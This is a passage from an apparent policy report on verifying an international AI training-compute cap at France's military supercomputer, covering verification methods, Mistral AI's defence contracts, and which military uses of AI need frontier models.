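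Yonadav Shavit proposed a more complete system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the owner would keep a record of the training process. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask the owner to account for them. They would check the explanation by repeating small parts of the training to see whether they got the same weights. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would be evidence of cheating.

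For Asgard, the repetition would have to take place on a sealed computer inside the French site, and only a pass or fail result could leave the building. France would have to trust that the computer didn't leak military data, and the inspectors would have to trust that France hadn't rigged it to pass everything. Disarmament researchers have faced the same problem with nuclear warheads and built prototype "information barriers", devices that measure a secret object and show only a red or green light. No arms control treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a warhead.

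### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for letting inspectors into a secret site. A member state that suspects a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, including military bases. The inspected state can't refuse. The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection as frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters vote.

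The rules give the host time to prepare. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The two sides then negotiate the perimeter of the site while inspectors monitor vehicles leaving it. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

Inside the perimeter, the host may use managed access. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. Most of the measures listed in the treaty have a plausible equivalent at Asgard:

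| Measure in the Convention | Possible equivalent at Asgard |
|---|---|
| Remove papers and cover sensitive equipment | Hide cabling, labels and neighbouring rooms, but leave chip serial numbers visible |
| Log off computers | Stop classified work and clear the screens before the visit |
| Test samples only for relevant chemicals | Release only the size of each run, or whether it exceeded the cap |
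| Let inspectors choose some buildings at random | Let inspectors choose some servers at random |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Admit one agreed inspector to the machine room |

The restriction on samples is the most useful idea to borrow. Inspectors at a chemical plant may suspect that a tank holds nerve agent when it holds a company's secret product. Their equipment can compare the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so they learn that it isn't nerve agent without learning what it is. A good test for AI training would similarly show that a run was below the cap without identifying the model.

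But the treaty treats computers as secrets that the host can switch off or cover, and in an AI inspection the computer is the suspected equipment. Nerve agent leaves chemical traces, whereas a training run leaves little evidence on a chip once the operator has cleared its memory and moved the weights elsewhere. If France had 108 hours to remove evidence, inspectors could confirm the number of chips but not what the chips did the previous month. Managed access would therefore have to be combined with records that accumulate between visits and that France could not alter.

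The precedent has also been tested less than one might expect from its long history. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection, though Britain ran trial inspections at its own military sites while countries were negotiating the treaty, which helped persuade governments that managed access could work. The treaty's routine inspections are common, including at sites where armies keep old chemical munitions.

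France ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995 without amending its constitution, even though the treaty allows challenge inspections anywhere on French territory. A French escort team accompanies the inspectors. An AI agreement with similar escorts might avoid one of the objections the Constitutional Council raised to the International Criminal Court, but escorts would not help with foreign vetoes over training runs.

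### Can inspection protect military secrets?

French officials could reasonably object that any useful inspection would leak something. They restrict maintenance of Asgard to cleared French citizens, so they would be unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Details that seem harmless individually, such as the model of a network switch or the hours when the machine is busiest, could become revealing after years of visits. Monitoring equipment is a bigger risk than visitors. A foreign-made device attached to a secret computer could record its data or give an attacker a way into a network that France had cut off from outside access.

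History supports the objection. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence for its own purposes. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly to excuse its obstruction, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss.

Distrust of the chips would also complicate inspection. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip the company sold there, which Nvidia denied. If France used attestation based on Nvidia's keys, China would have to trust an American company to certify a French military computer, and France would have to trust that the feature didn't give Washington extra information.

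Verification researchers reply that inspectors can learn what they need from much less information than this objection assumes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a treaty could omit a method that a state found too intrusive, or keep working if someone defeated one.

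The design of the devices could also reduce the risk. France and the other parties could inspect the plans together, buy many identical units and choose at random which to install and which to take apart. French staff could read every outgoing message before releasing it, provided the messages were short and in a fixed format. A single line each month confirming that no run had exceeded the cap would leave very little room to smuggle out a military secret. The inspectors would need to be able to tell if France altered or withheld the message, and a digital signature could make that possible.

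This reply is convincing about what is possible in principle, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. The human methods would be especially difficult at Asgard, where a whistleblower would probably have to disclose a defence secret. A state could promise legal protection, but an engineer might well doubt that it would hold.

The objection is therefore weak against a cap near the frontier and much stronger against the lower cap in the MIRI draft. To verify a cap near the frontier, France could offer a periodic chip count with escorts, covered equipment and inspectors from countries it trusts. The count would reveal Asgard's size, a modest loss given what its American supplier already knows. To verify the MIRI draft's cap, inspectors would need reliable evidence about individual runs, which for now they could get only through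 the close supervision that the ministry would find hardest to accept.

Using existing technology, France could offer a cruder alternative: dividing Asgard into groups of 32 H100-class chips and removing the fast connections between them. Each group would need about 90 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data. Each group would still have about 2.5 terabytes of memory, enough to run most current open models. Determined engineers could combine the work of several groups over slow connections, so the division would make a banned run slower and more conspicuous without ruling it out. It would also make the machine poor at training the ministry's own models.

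## Mistral as supplier to the ministry, Helsing and Airbus

For general-purpose AI, the armed forces depend mainly on Mistral AI, a Paris company that former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. Mistral develops its models for civilian customers, then adapts them for military ones. A cap on civilian training could therefore affect the armed forces even if the treaty exempted them, because their main supplier would still have to comply.

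### Two agreements with the ministry

Mistral's formal relationship with AMIAD began on 4 March 2025, when Rondepierre and Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, signed a memorandum of understanding in front of the minister at the opening of the agency's research hub. The Ministère des Armées said they would do joint research on robotics, automation, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and embedded models (which run inside equipment), and that Mistral would also turn some of its technology into products for the forces. In April 2026 Mistral AI listed the same topics in a short customer story, *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), but reported no results.

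The ministry notified Mistral of a three-year purchasing framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026, so it should run until December 2028. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that all the armed forces, directorates and services can use it, as can public bodies attached to the ministry, including the atomic energy commission (CEA), the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service.

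The CEA stands out because it works on nuclear weapons, but it also does a great deal of civilian research. Its right to buy from Mistral is not evidence that anyone uses the models to design warheads.

According to Army Recognition, the agreement covers foundation models, assistants, document-processing tools, custom agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) and related services. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value. Even a published ceiling would not have shown actual spending, because a framework agreement sets the terms for later orders.

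The known uses of Mistral's technology are mostly office work and planning. Thierry says it is used for arms contracts and naval missions, and by Pendragon, a robotic unit. Army Recognition expects army staffs to use the models to summarise orders, translate manuals and search maintenance records, though it infers this from Mistral's product range.

### From a civilian model to a military one

The ministry does not appear to have said which of Mistral's models it runs. A plausible candidate is Mistral Large 4, which the company presented on 6 October 2026. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) puts it at about 1 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. This design means the model needs much less computation to train and run than its size suggests, but the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory.

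Mistral trains such a model on huge amounts of text and code, then uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as fixing a faulty program. This training doesn't require military data, and a bank or carmaker could use the same model.

Mistral gives the customer a copy of the weights. At one byte per weight, Large 4 takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive that someone could carry into a room with no internet connection. Mistral promised to publish the weights on 27 October. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) described the company as betting on European sovereignty in a contest between American and Chinese open models.

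Engineers adapt the model for military use by fine-tuning it. Mistral said it would do this on defence data, according to Marchandon. Engineers can train the model to predict the next token in military documents, or train it on sample questions with approved answers. The new weights may retain fragments of the documents, so the ministry has to protect the weights as carefully as the documents, even if anyone can download the original model.

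The ministry runs the fine-tuned model on French state infrastructure, where neither Mistral nor a foreign government can withdraw it. This advantage became more obvious in 2026. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, describes a growing European view that an American export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was the "kill switch" scenario the EU had feared.

### Where a cap would break the chain

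A training cap would mainly affect the first step. The table compares a cap near the frontier with the much stricter MIRI draft. For a Mistral model like Large 4, the table uses an assumed 20 trillion training tokens, because Chinese developers have disclosed about 15 to 36 trillion for some of their open models. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any reinforcement learning.

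| Step | Training compute | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral trains a general model | About 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed | Banned |
| The ministry copies the weights | None | No effect | No effect from the training limits |
| Engineers fine-tune on a billion tokens of defence text | About 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed without a report |
| The ministry runs the result | None | No effect | Allowed, but inspectors can visit larger clusters |

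A billion tokens is roughly two million pages, and the ministry could use more than 30 times that amount before it had to report anything under the MIRI draft. France could therefore keep adapting its existing models for years, but it could not have a successor to Large 4 trained on a similar scale.

Running Large 4 would take little hardware compared with a supercomputer. Sixteen H100 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy of the model and some working space. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to that size to go unregistered, so a small headquarters could run its own copy on an undeclared cluster. A service for the whole ministry would need many more chips.

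The ministry's legal right to keep using the models is less clear than its physical ability to. The terms of its licence after December 2028 do not appear to be public. An open licence would secure that right for models Mistral publishes, but perhaps not for versions it made specially for the ministry. French negotiators could resolve this cheaply by buying permanent rights before any cap took effect.

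A cap could also harm Mistral's business. Kobie (2026), in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*, reported in September that Mistral had raised the €3 billion for frontier research and sovereign open-weight systems. If a treaty banned the research, investors would have less reason to fund it. Mistral could still sell computing, software and its engineers' labour, but the armed forces would be relying on a company with poorer prospects.

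Exempting only the armed forces would do little to help. The ministry's budget of about €285 million a year for AI and data is less than a tenth of what Mistral raised in that one round. The ministry can afford Mistral's models because civilian customers and investors pay for most of their development. To keep getting stronger models, France would also need an exemption for Mistral's general training, and Mistral could then sell the results to anyone. Other countries would reasonably see that as an exemption for the French AI industry.

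France could try to prevent this by letting Mistral train an exempt model solely for the armed forces. But the state would have to replace the commercial revenue, and inspectors would have to confirm that the weights and the lessons from training them never reached Mistral's civilian products. Confirming this would be very difficult if the same engineers worked on both the military model and the civilian products.

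### Helsing and vision-language-action models

Mistral's partnership with Helsing, a German defence technology company founded in 2021, is more closely tied to combat. Helsing makes strike drones, which Ukraine has deployed, and electronic-warfare technology for the Eurofighter combat aircraft. On 10 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, Helsing (2025) announced that the two companies would jointly develop vision-language-action models. It said the models would help military platforms understand their surroundings, communicate naturally with operators and support faster decisions.

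A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. The Next Web (2025) described these models as an emerging field. Most published work is on civilian robots, but the same method could steer a drone or a ground vehicle.

The software first divides an image into patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, in the form the language model uses for words. The model processes these lists together with the instruction and predicts the robot's next movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. In RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each part of a movement, such as how far the robot's arm should move left, could take one of 256 values. The robot made the movement, the camera took another picture and the cycle started again.

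Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. The robot can then use information that isn't in the recordings. RT-2, a robot model trained this way, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, against 32% for its predecessor. A drone with similar abilities might follow an order such as "stay behind the trees and keep the second lorry in view" even if no one had programmed a rule for lorries.

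Speed is a serious limitation. The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second, too few to keep a drone steady in wind. A practical design would leave rapid corrections to an ordinary autopilot and use the larger model to decide where to go. The model would also have to fit on board, since an enemy can jam the radio link to a distant computer.

These constraints favour small models, which a cap would hardly affect. OpenVLA, an open model that American university researchers and their partners released in 2024, has about 7 billion weights and can run on one high-end gaming graphics card. Its robot training used 64 Nvidia A100 chips for 14 days, or about 10²² FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is at the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap.

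A larger model could still help build the smaller one, for example by labelling video or generating practice missions, and a cap would eventually limit the quality of that help. But Helsing could use existing models for this, and recordings of real military operations are probably harder to obtain than computing power.

The partnership's progress is unclear. Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), published 14 months after the announcement, restates the partnership's aims, and neither company appears to have named a delivered product. Helsing's Centaur software flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in air-combat tests in 2025, but Helsing did not attribute that system to Mistral. The partnership is therefore weak evidence that European weapons already depend on Mistral's models.

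### The Airbus agreements

Airbus (2026) announced its own partnership with Mistral on 28 May. It is buying licences for the full range of Mistral's products and can run the models on its own premises or in trusted clouds. The agreement covers commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space. It also guarantees Airbus access to Mistral's leading researchers and influence over what Mistral develops, which the ministry has not publicly claimed for itself.

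Airbus lists two military uses of Mistral's AI: a coding assistant for military applications at its defence subsidiary, and help with cyber investigations. Fabrice Valentin, who leads the group's AI strategy, discussed the partnership in *Fabrice Valentin (Airbus)* (2026), an interview with the French business site JDN. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* names the early civilian applications in its title.

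Airbus is also exploring the use of models on board aircraft and spacecraft, for example to recognise objects automatically. Valentin told JDN that automating aircraft remains long-term research. Aircraft engineers traditionally work to a failure probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), and certification authorities want to see exactly how the algorithms work. A language model gives probable answers, so engineers have to check its work with conventional tests or put a person at the right point in the process. These checks take years to develop, and a more powerful model would still need them.

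In November 2026 Airbus extended the cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). The extension seems to involve Stormshield, an Airbus subsidiary that makes network security products. Two months earlier, *Airbus va sécuriser les données de l'armée française* (Boero, 2026) reported that Airbus had won a separate 25-year contract to supply the ministry with gateways that secure data passing between classified and unprotected networks. If Airbus puts Mistral's models into its security products, the models could reach the forces outside AMIAD's framework agreement.

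A halt at a capability threshold would probably affect this cybersecurity work before anything else Mistral and Airbus do together, because a model that can help people find and repair weaknesses in a network can often help others break in.

### Do the contracts create a lobby against limits?

Mistral already has a large commercial interest in training bigger models, and its military contracts probably add little to it. The company does not appear to publish the military share of its revenue. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in January 2026 that he expected revenue to exceed €1 billion that year. If the ministry gave Mistral a tenth of its annual budget for AI and data, the payment would be less than 3% of €1 billion. Sales to Helsing and Airbus would increase the military share, though much of what Airbus buys is for civilian work.

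Mistral's opposition to strict rules also predates these contracts. In 2023 it campaigned against binding obligations for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising the company. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The final law kept binding duties for the most powerful models but eased some requirements for open models.

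Mensch also rejects much of the reasoning behind a cap. He told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, and compared talk of it to religion. In September 2026 he said the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He accepted that AI agents can behave unexpectedly and that companies need systems to contain them. But Mistral had no plans to slow down in developing advanced models, and he expected the next generation to close much of the gap with the American laboratories.

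Mensch's public case for continuing to build frontier models is mainly economic. *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (French Tech Journal, 2026) reports that he told a parliamentary inquiry Europe had about two years to secure a meaningful share of the value AI will create. In October he argued that Europe would get only "leftovers" if it stopped building such models. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he warned of a trade deficit and of foreign owners who could set a model's price and restrict its uses. Mistral planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

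All this suggests that Mistral would oppose a cap even without military customers. But the contracts give it a more persuasive argument to use with the government. A minister can more easily refuse to protect a company's profits than dismiss a warning that the armed forces will lose their only French supplier of large models. Officials who have built their systems around Mistral might make that argument for the company without being lobbied.

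Airbus could strengthen the campaign, since it employs far more people than Mistral and has influence in several European capitals. The two companies have lobbied together before, in July 2025, when Mensch and Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, were among more than 40 business leaders who asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. They were mostly defending civilian business, though, since the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that other companies had formed an alliance in December to "win" the race.

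A high enough cap on training compute might even benefit Mistral. If a treaty banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP while Mistral's largest models used a tenth of that, the leading laboratories would have to stop increasing the size of their training runs, but Mistral could continue until it reached the same limit. The leaders might stay ahead through better methods, but they could no longer use more compute than Mistral on a single run once it caught up. The lower cap in the MIRI draft would stop Mistral at once and preserve its American competitors' lead. Mistral therefore has much better reason to oppose a low cap than a high one, although Mensch does not appear to have made that distinction.

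Mistral has accepted milder obligations. In July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on assessing and reducing severe risks. On 9 November 2026 it and nine other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron had organised. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk.

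Mensch had refused to slow down only six weeks earlier, and Mistral's signature of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is consistent with that refusal. Signing also required little of Mistral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed too, so the company took on no burden that these competitors avoided. Macron had spent years promoting Mistral as a symbol of French innovation, and a refusal to sign would have embarrassed them both. The text also includes a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which Mistral would want anyway. The signature is therefore reasonable evidence that Mistral would tolerate duties to test and report, but almost no evidence about whether it would accept a cap.

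### Could an exemption cover France alone?

An exemption for the French armed forces would be simplest if one French organisation trained, adapted and used each model on French soil. But Mistral also supplies Helsing, which has its headquarters in Munich, and Airbus, which runs its defence division from nearby. In February 2026 Mistral announced that it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden. A rule that exempted only training in France would not cover military work in Sweden.

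Suppose Mistral trained a model above the cap under a French exemption, and Helsing wanted to put a version of it in drones for the German army. If the treaty let France export the weights, Germany would benefit from the exemption without having one of its own. Other allies would ask for the weights too, and the French exemption would become a European or NATO one. If the treaty forbade the export, Helsing would need a weaker model for its German customers, and Mistral would have to withhold its exempt work from a close partner.

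Joint weapons programmes would make the problem worse. Airbus leads the programme to build the Eurodrone, a large surveillance aircraft for Germany, France, Italy and Spain. La Lettre reported in November that the French forces remained in the programme despite a legal dispute between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault. If the aircraft carried an exempt French AI model, Airbus would have to remove or replace the model in the other countries' versions, then test and maintain both versions.

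France and Germany agreed in 2019 on a way to handle similar conflicts over conventional arms. Neither government normally blocks the other's exports of equipment outside their joint programmes if components from its own industry make up less than 20% of the value. That rule would be awkward to apply to AI, because a model's weights might account for a tiny part of a drone's price but most of its ability to find a target. Each drone also needs its own engine, while one delivered copy of the weights can be installed across a whole fleet.

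The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for treating the two countries differently. It recognises France as a nuclear-weapon state and forbids Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. ArianeGroup, owned jointly by Airbus and the French company Safran, still builds the missiles for France's nuclear submarines while running civilian space factories in Germany. A Franco-German group can evidently keep French military work separate when the state insists on it and pays for it.

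But ArianeGroup makes missiles as separate products at controlled sites, whereas Mistral derives its military models from the general model it sells to everyone. France could fairly easily separate the secret fine-tuning, which needs no exemption under a cap near the frontier and usually none under the MIRI draft. The general training, which France would find hardest to separate, does need an exemption under a low cap.

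A Franco-German exemption would suit the companies better, but Paris would need Berlin's support. Germany was not among the six states that signed the Paris Call, though that doesn't show its position on a cap. The EU has also shown some resistance to French military AI projects. *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (La Lettre, October 2026) reported that Arcadia, a command system involving Mistral, had failed to win European funding because it seemed too French. Germany would have even less reason to push for an exemption that let Mistral train larger models but left German developers under the cap.

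## Which military uses need frontier models

It would be difficult to exempt Mistral's general training from a cap, but France would only need to try if its forces needed models beyond the cap. Some defence AI runs on a module smaller than a credit card, while other uses would benefit from the best model anyone has. Ministers tend to talk about all these uses as one thing.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense* (2025), AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, sorts the ministry's uses of AI into three groups. The first is office AI, which the ministry needs much as any large employer does. The second is AI for planners and intelligence analysts, who use it when they have time to think about its answers. The third is embedded AI, which works in real time inside equipment such as missiles and aircraft electronics.

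To test whether a use needs frontier models, suppose a freeze took effect now. Nobody could train a model more capable than today's best, but everyone could keep running and fine-tuning the models they had. A real compute cap would limit capability less exactly, because training methods would keep improving. A military use would suffer under the freeze if today's models couldn't yet do the job. It might also suffer if today's models were good enough only until an opponent got better ones, although this would be less likely if the freeze bound the opponent too.

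### Drones, sensors and aircraft

An aiming aid or a drone's camera has to recognise a few kinds of object in a fraction of a second, using little electricity. The models in YOLOv8, a widely used family of object detectors from 2023, have from about 3 million to 68 million weights. Mistral Large 4 has roughly 15,000 times as many weights as the largest of these models.

Detectors are also cheap to train. The largest YOLOv8 model needs about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations to process an image, and about three times as many to learn from it. Showing it 118,000 images 500 times each would take:

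118,000 × 500 × 3 × 2.6 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A training run would have to be about 200 times larger before the MIRI draft required a report.

Autonomous air combat is harder, but it doesn't need a frontier model either. Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD wanted to train software in the air force's simulators, where it would learn by fighting a computer opponent, much as Go programs learn by playing. The software would fly a real aircraft later, but he gave no date. American engineers had already tested such software in 2023 on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human pilot.

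Rondepierre also said that jamming over Ukraine was almost constant, so France would need autonomy in everything it flew. This again favours models small enough to fit on board. In February 2026, AMIAD agreed to set up a joint laboratory for robots and drones with ENSTA, an engineering school, according to Theatrum Belli's *Ministère des Armées* (2026). A freeze on frontier models would hardly affect this work, except for the more ambitious vision-language-action models that Mistral and Helsing are developing.

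### Pendragon, the robotic unit

Pendragon is a combat unit of ground robots and drones that the French Army is building with AMIAD. When they presented the project in 2025, they aimed to demonstrate it in summer 2026 and have it ready for operations in 2027. They do not appear to have published results from a demonstration.

Thierry reports that Mistral's technology helps run the unit, but the size of the models and exactly what they control do not seem to be public. A sensible design would use a language model to turn a commander's order into tasks, such as sending two drones to watch a road while a ground robot waits behind a wall. Smaller models on each machine would handle steering and obstacle avoidance.

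Even the language model could be fairly small. Mistral Small 3, an open model from January 2025, has 24 billion weights. If engineers compress each weight to half a byte, the model takes up 12 gigabytes, which a computer in a vehicle can hold.

A freeze therefore wouldn't stop Pendragon, but it might limit how long the robots could work without human help. A stronger model would probably cope better if the road were blocked and two of the drones had lost contact. With today's models, the unit would need human help more often. The forces might want that anyway, since Rondepierre said nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders couldn't control.

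### Staff work and intelligence analysis

Today's models can draft a contract, translate a manual or summarise a long report, and a freeze would not remove these abilities. The army also has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a Defense News article reposted by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, describes how officers use it to retrieve operational data, condense information and draft possible courses of action, while commanders still make the decisions.

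For staff work, the main drawback of a freeze would be that error rates would fall more slowly from today's level. Engineers could still reduce errors by improving the software around the model, for example by having the model quote the passage behind each answer so that an officer can check it.

Intelligence agencies face a similar choice but have more to gain from stronger models. The French company ChapsVision sells them a platform called ArgonOS. According to Biggs (2026), in *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir*, it connects an agency's own data with public sources and runs locally. TechCentral.ie's *German intelligence service opts for French Palantir alternative* (2026) reports that several French agencies already use it, including the domestic intelligence service.

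Much of this work consists of searching, translating and transcribing. The largest version of Whisper, an open speech-recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, has only about 1.5 billion weights. Satellite imagery often needs specialised models trained on unusual data. AMIAD has worked with Mistral on hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of colour and can help analysts tell a camouflage net from real leaves.

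Frontier models matter more for long investigations. Suppose an analyst asked an AI agent to search thousands of shipping records and intercepted messages to find out which front company was buying parts for a missile factory. If the job took 100 steps and the agent got each one right 99% of the time, it would get them all right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that would rise to 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but modest gains in reliability can still determine whether an agency can trust an agent with such work.

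### Arcadia, the command system

Arcadia is the general staff's planned command platform, the French equivalent of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. It is meant to combine data from satellites, radars, drones and soldiers into a single picture of the battlefield. In a typical system of this kind, a small model near the sensor might identify a vehicle in an image. The platform records the time and position, checks whether another sensor has reported the same vehicle, and puts it on the commander's map. A language model can then answer questions about the map or help draft a plan.

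NATO began training its staff on Maven in August 2025. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said this raised questions of digital sovereignty, as Ruitenberg reported in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026). France has developed Arcadia with Mistral, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI, an image-analysis subsidiary of the engine maker Safran. Arcadia builds on Artemis, an earlier ministry project for processing large amounts of defence data. The army had already tried Arcadia in the exercises Dacian Fall, in Romania, and Orion 26, in France, and planned to test it with allies in Poland in June 2026.

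Arcadia's design differs from Maven's in ways that have little to do with the quality of the language model. Command posts would use servers in the field, so a unit that lost contact could carry on with its own data. Justel also wanted an open system that any manufacturer could connect to, without one company owning the data. He said Arcadia followed NATO's standards for connecting national networks and that Maven hadn't integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles of those standards and that it was seeking official certification.

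The ministry presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026, but it will not enter service before the end of 2027 (Lausson, 2026, *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*). Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) reports that the chief of the defence staff argued that control of data was central to sovereignty and that France couldn't leave it to China or the United States.

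The early partners may not win the main contracts. La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026) describes a multi-billion-euro programme in which Thales plans to bid for every layer. Thales built its own contender in five months, but it competes with ChapsVision and the Danish software company Systematic.

France had hoped for European support for Arcadia. Member states proposed nine projects for a new EU category, "European Defence Projects of Common Interest", which can receive money from the EU's defence industry programme. In its *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* of 3 July 2026, the European Commission chose five and left out Arcadia. The other rejected projects included land combat robots and a shared European data space for military AI. The Commission found that the objectives of all four were not clear enough and that the projects were not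 yet mature enough, including in their plans to bring together a range of companies.

The Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026) announced the final list of five projects on 28 September. The Commission said the rejected projects had solid potential, could apply again and might receive money for further development.

The financial loss was tiny. According to internal German government notes obtained by Politico and summarised in TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, Brussels had initially earmarked €3.3 million for Arcadia, and France tried in vain to keep it. That is about 0.3% of even a €1 billion programme. European approval would have been more useful than the money, because it could have helped persuade other countries to buy the system.

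Germany is the most important of these potential customers. TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* reports that in July Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz committed their countries to examining a European alternative to Palantir's software. Their declaration named Arcadia but added "comparable German solutions". The German notes warn against replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones, and say Arcadia must not undermine Germany's own platform. They describe Arcadia's technology as exclusively French, which seems to understate Airbus's role.

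These disputes concern ownership, data and standards. Neither the Commission's decision nor the German objections, as reported, are based on weaknesses in Arcadia's language model. Maven's history also suggests that a command system can be useful without a language model. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared.

If a freeze began now, Arcadia would enter service with a model at least a year old. Arcadia could still combine the sensor data and show commanders the battlefield. Commanders would lose possible improvements in planning, which might matter if an opponent's staff could react faster with a stronger model.

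### Cyber attack and defence

In cyber conflict, a small advantage in ability can give one side access that the other doesn't know about. An attacker looks for a software flaw that could let an outsider in, then develops an exploit, a way of using the flaw. A defender tries to find and repair the flaw first.

An AI agent can do much of this work. It reads the program's code, guesses where a mistake might be and feeds the program unusual data to see whether it fails. If it does, the agent tries to use the failure to take control of the machine. Because the agent can check automatically whether an attempt worked, it can make thousands of attempts without a person judging each one.

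In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unsure how much better the model was than others at finding them in practice.

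An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender with the source code can often repair a flaw without one, so an older model that finds flaws well may be nearly as useful for repairs. The evidence on Mythos therefore supports the need for a frontier model more strongly in military cyber attack, and in testing one's own networks, than in routine repairs.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A French cyber officer using Fable might therefore get the weaker model for the requests that needed the stronger one. Europeans had already learned from the American export ban on both models in 2026 that they could lose access altogether.

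Access alone would not solve the problem, because France could not sensibly send the code of a missile or a secret radio to an American company's servers. Entrusting an offensive operation to a foreign supplier would be even harder. French forces benefit when Glasswing's members fix commercial software that the forces also use, but nobody in the programme is likely to check software that only the French military has.

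Most of France's military cyber work is secret. France published a doctrine for offensive cyber operations in 2019, and AMIAD works for the cyber command, but the ministry does not appear to have disclosed which models it uses to find or exploit software flaws. The best cyber agents probably need models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, which France could run on Asgard but not on a laptop at a forward base.

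### What would a six-month lag cost a defender?

The best models France could run privately are open-weight models, which anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the leading closed models by about six to seven months on cyber tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The harm from waiting for an open model depends partly on how long repairs take. Suppose an attacker can use a new closed model as soon as it appears, while the defender has to wait six and a half months for a comparable open one. For simplicity, assume each side finds the same flaw as soon as it has its model.

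| Time needed to install the repair | Exposure without a lag | Exposure with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9.5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18.5 months |

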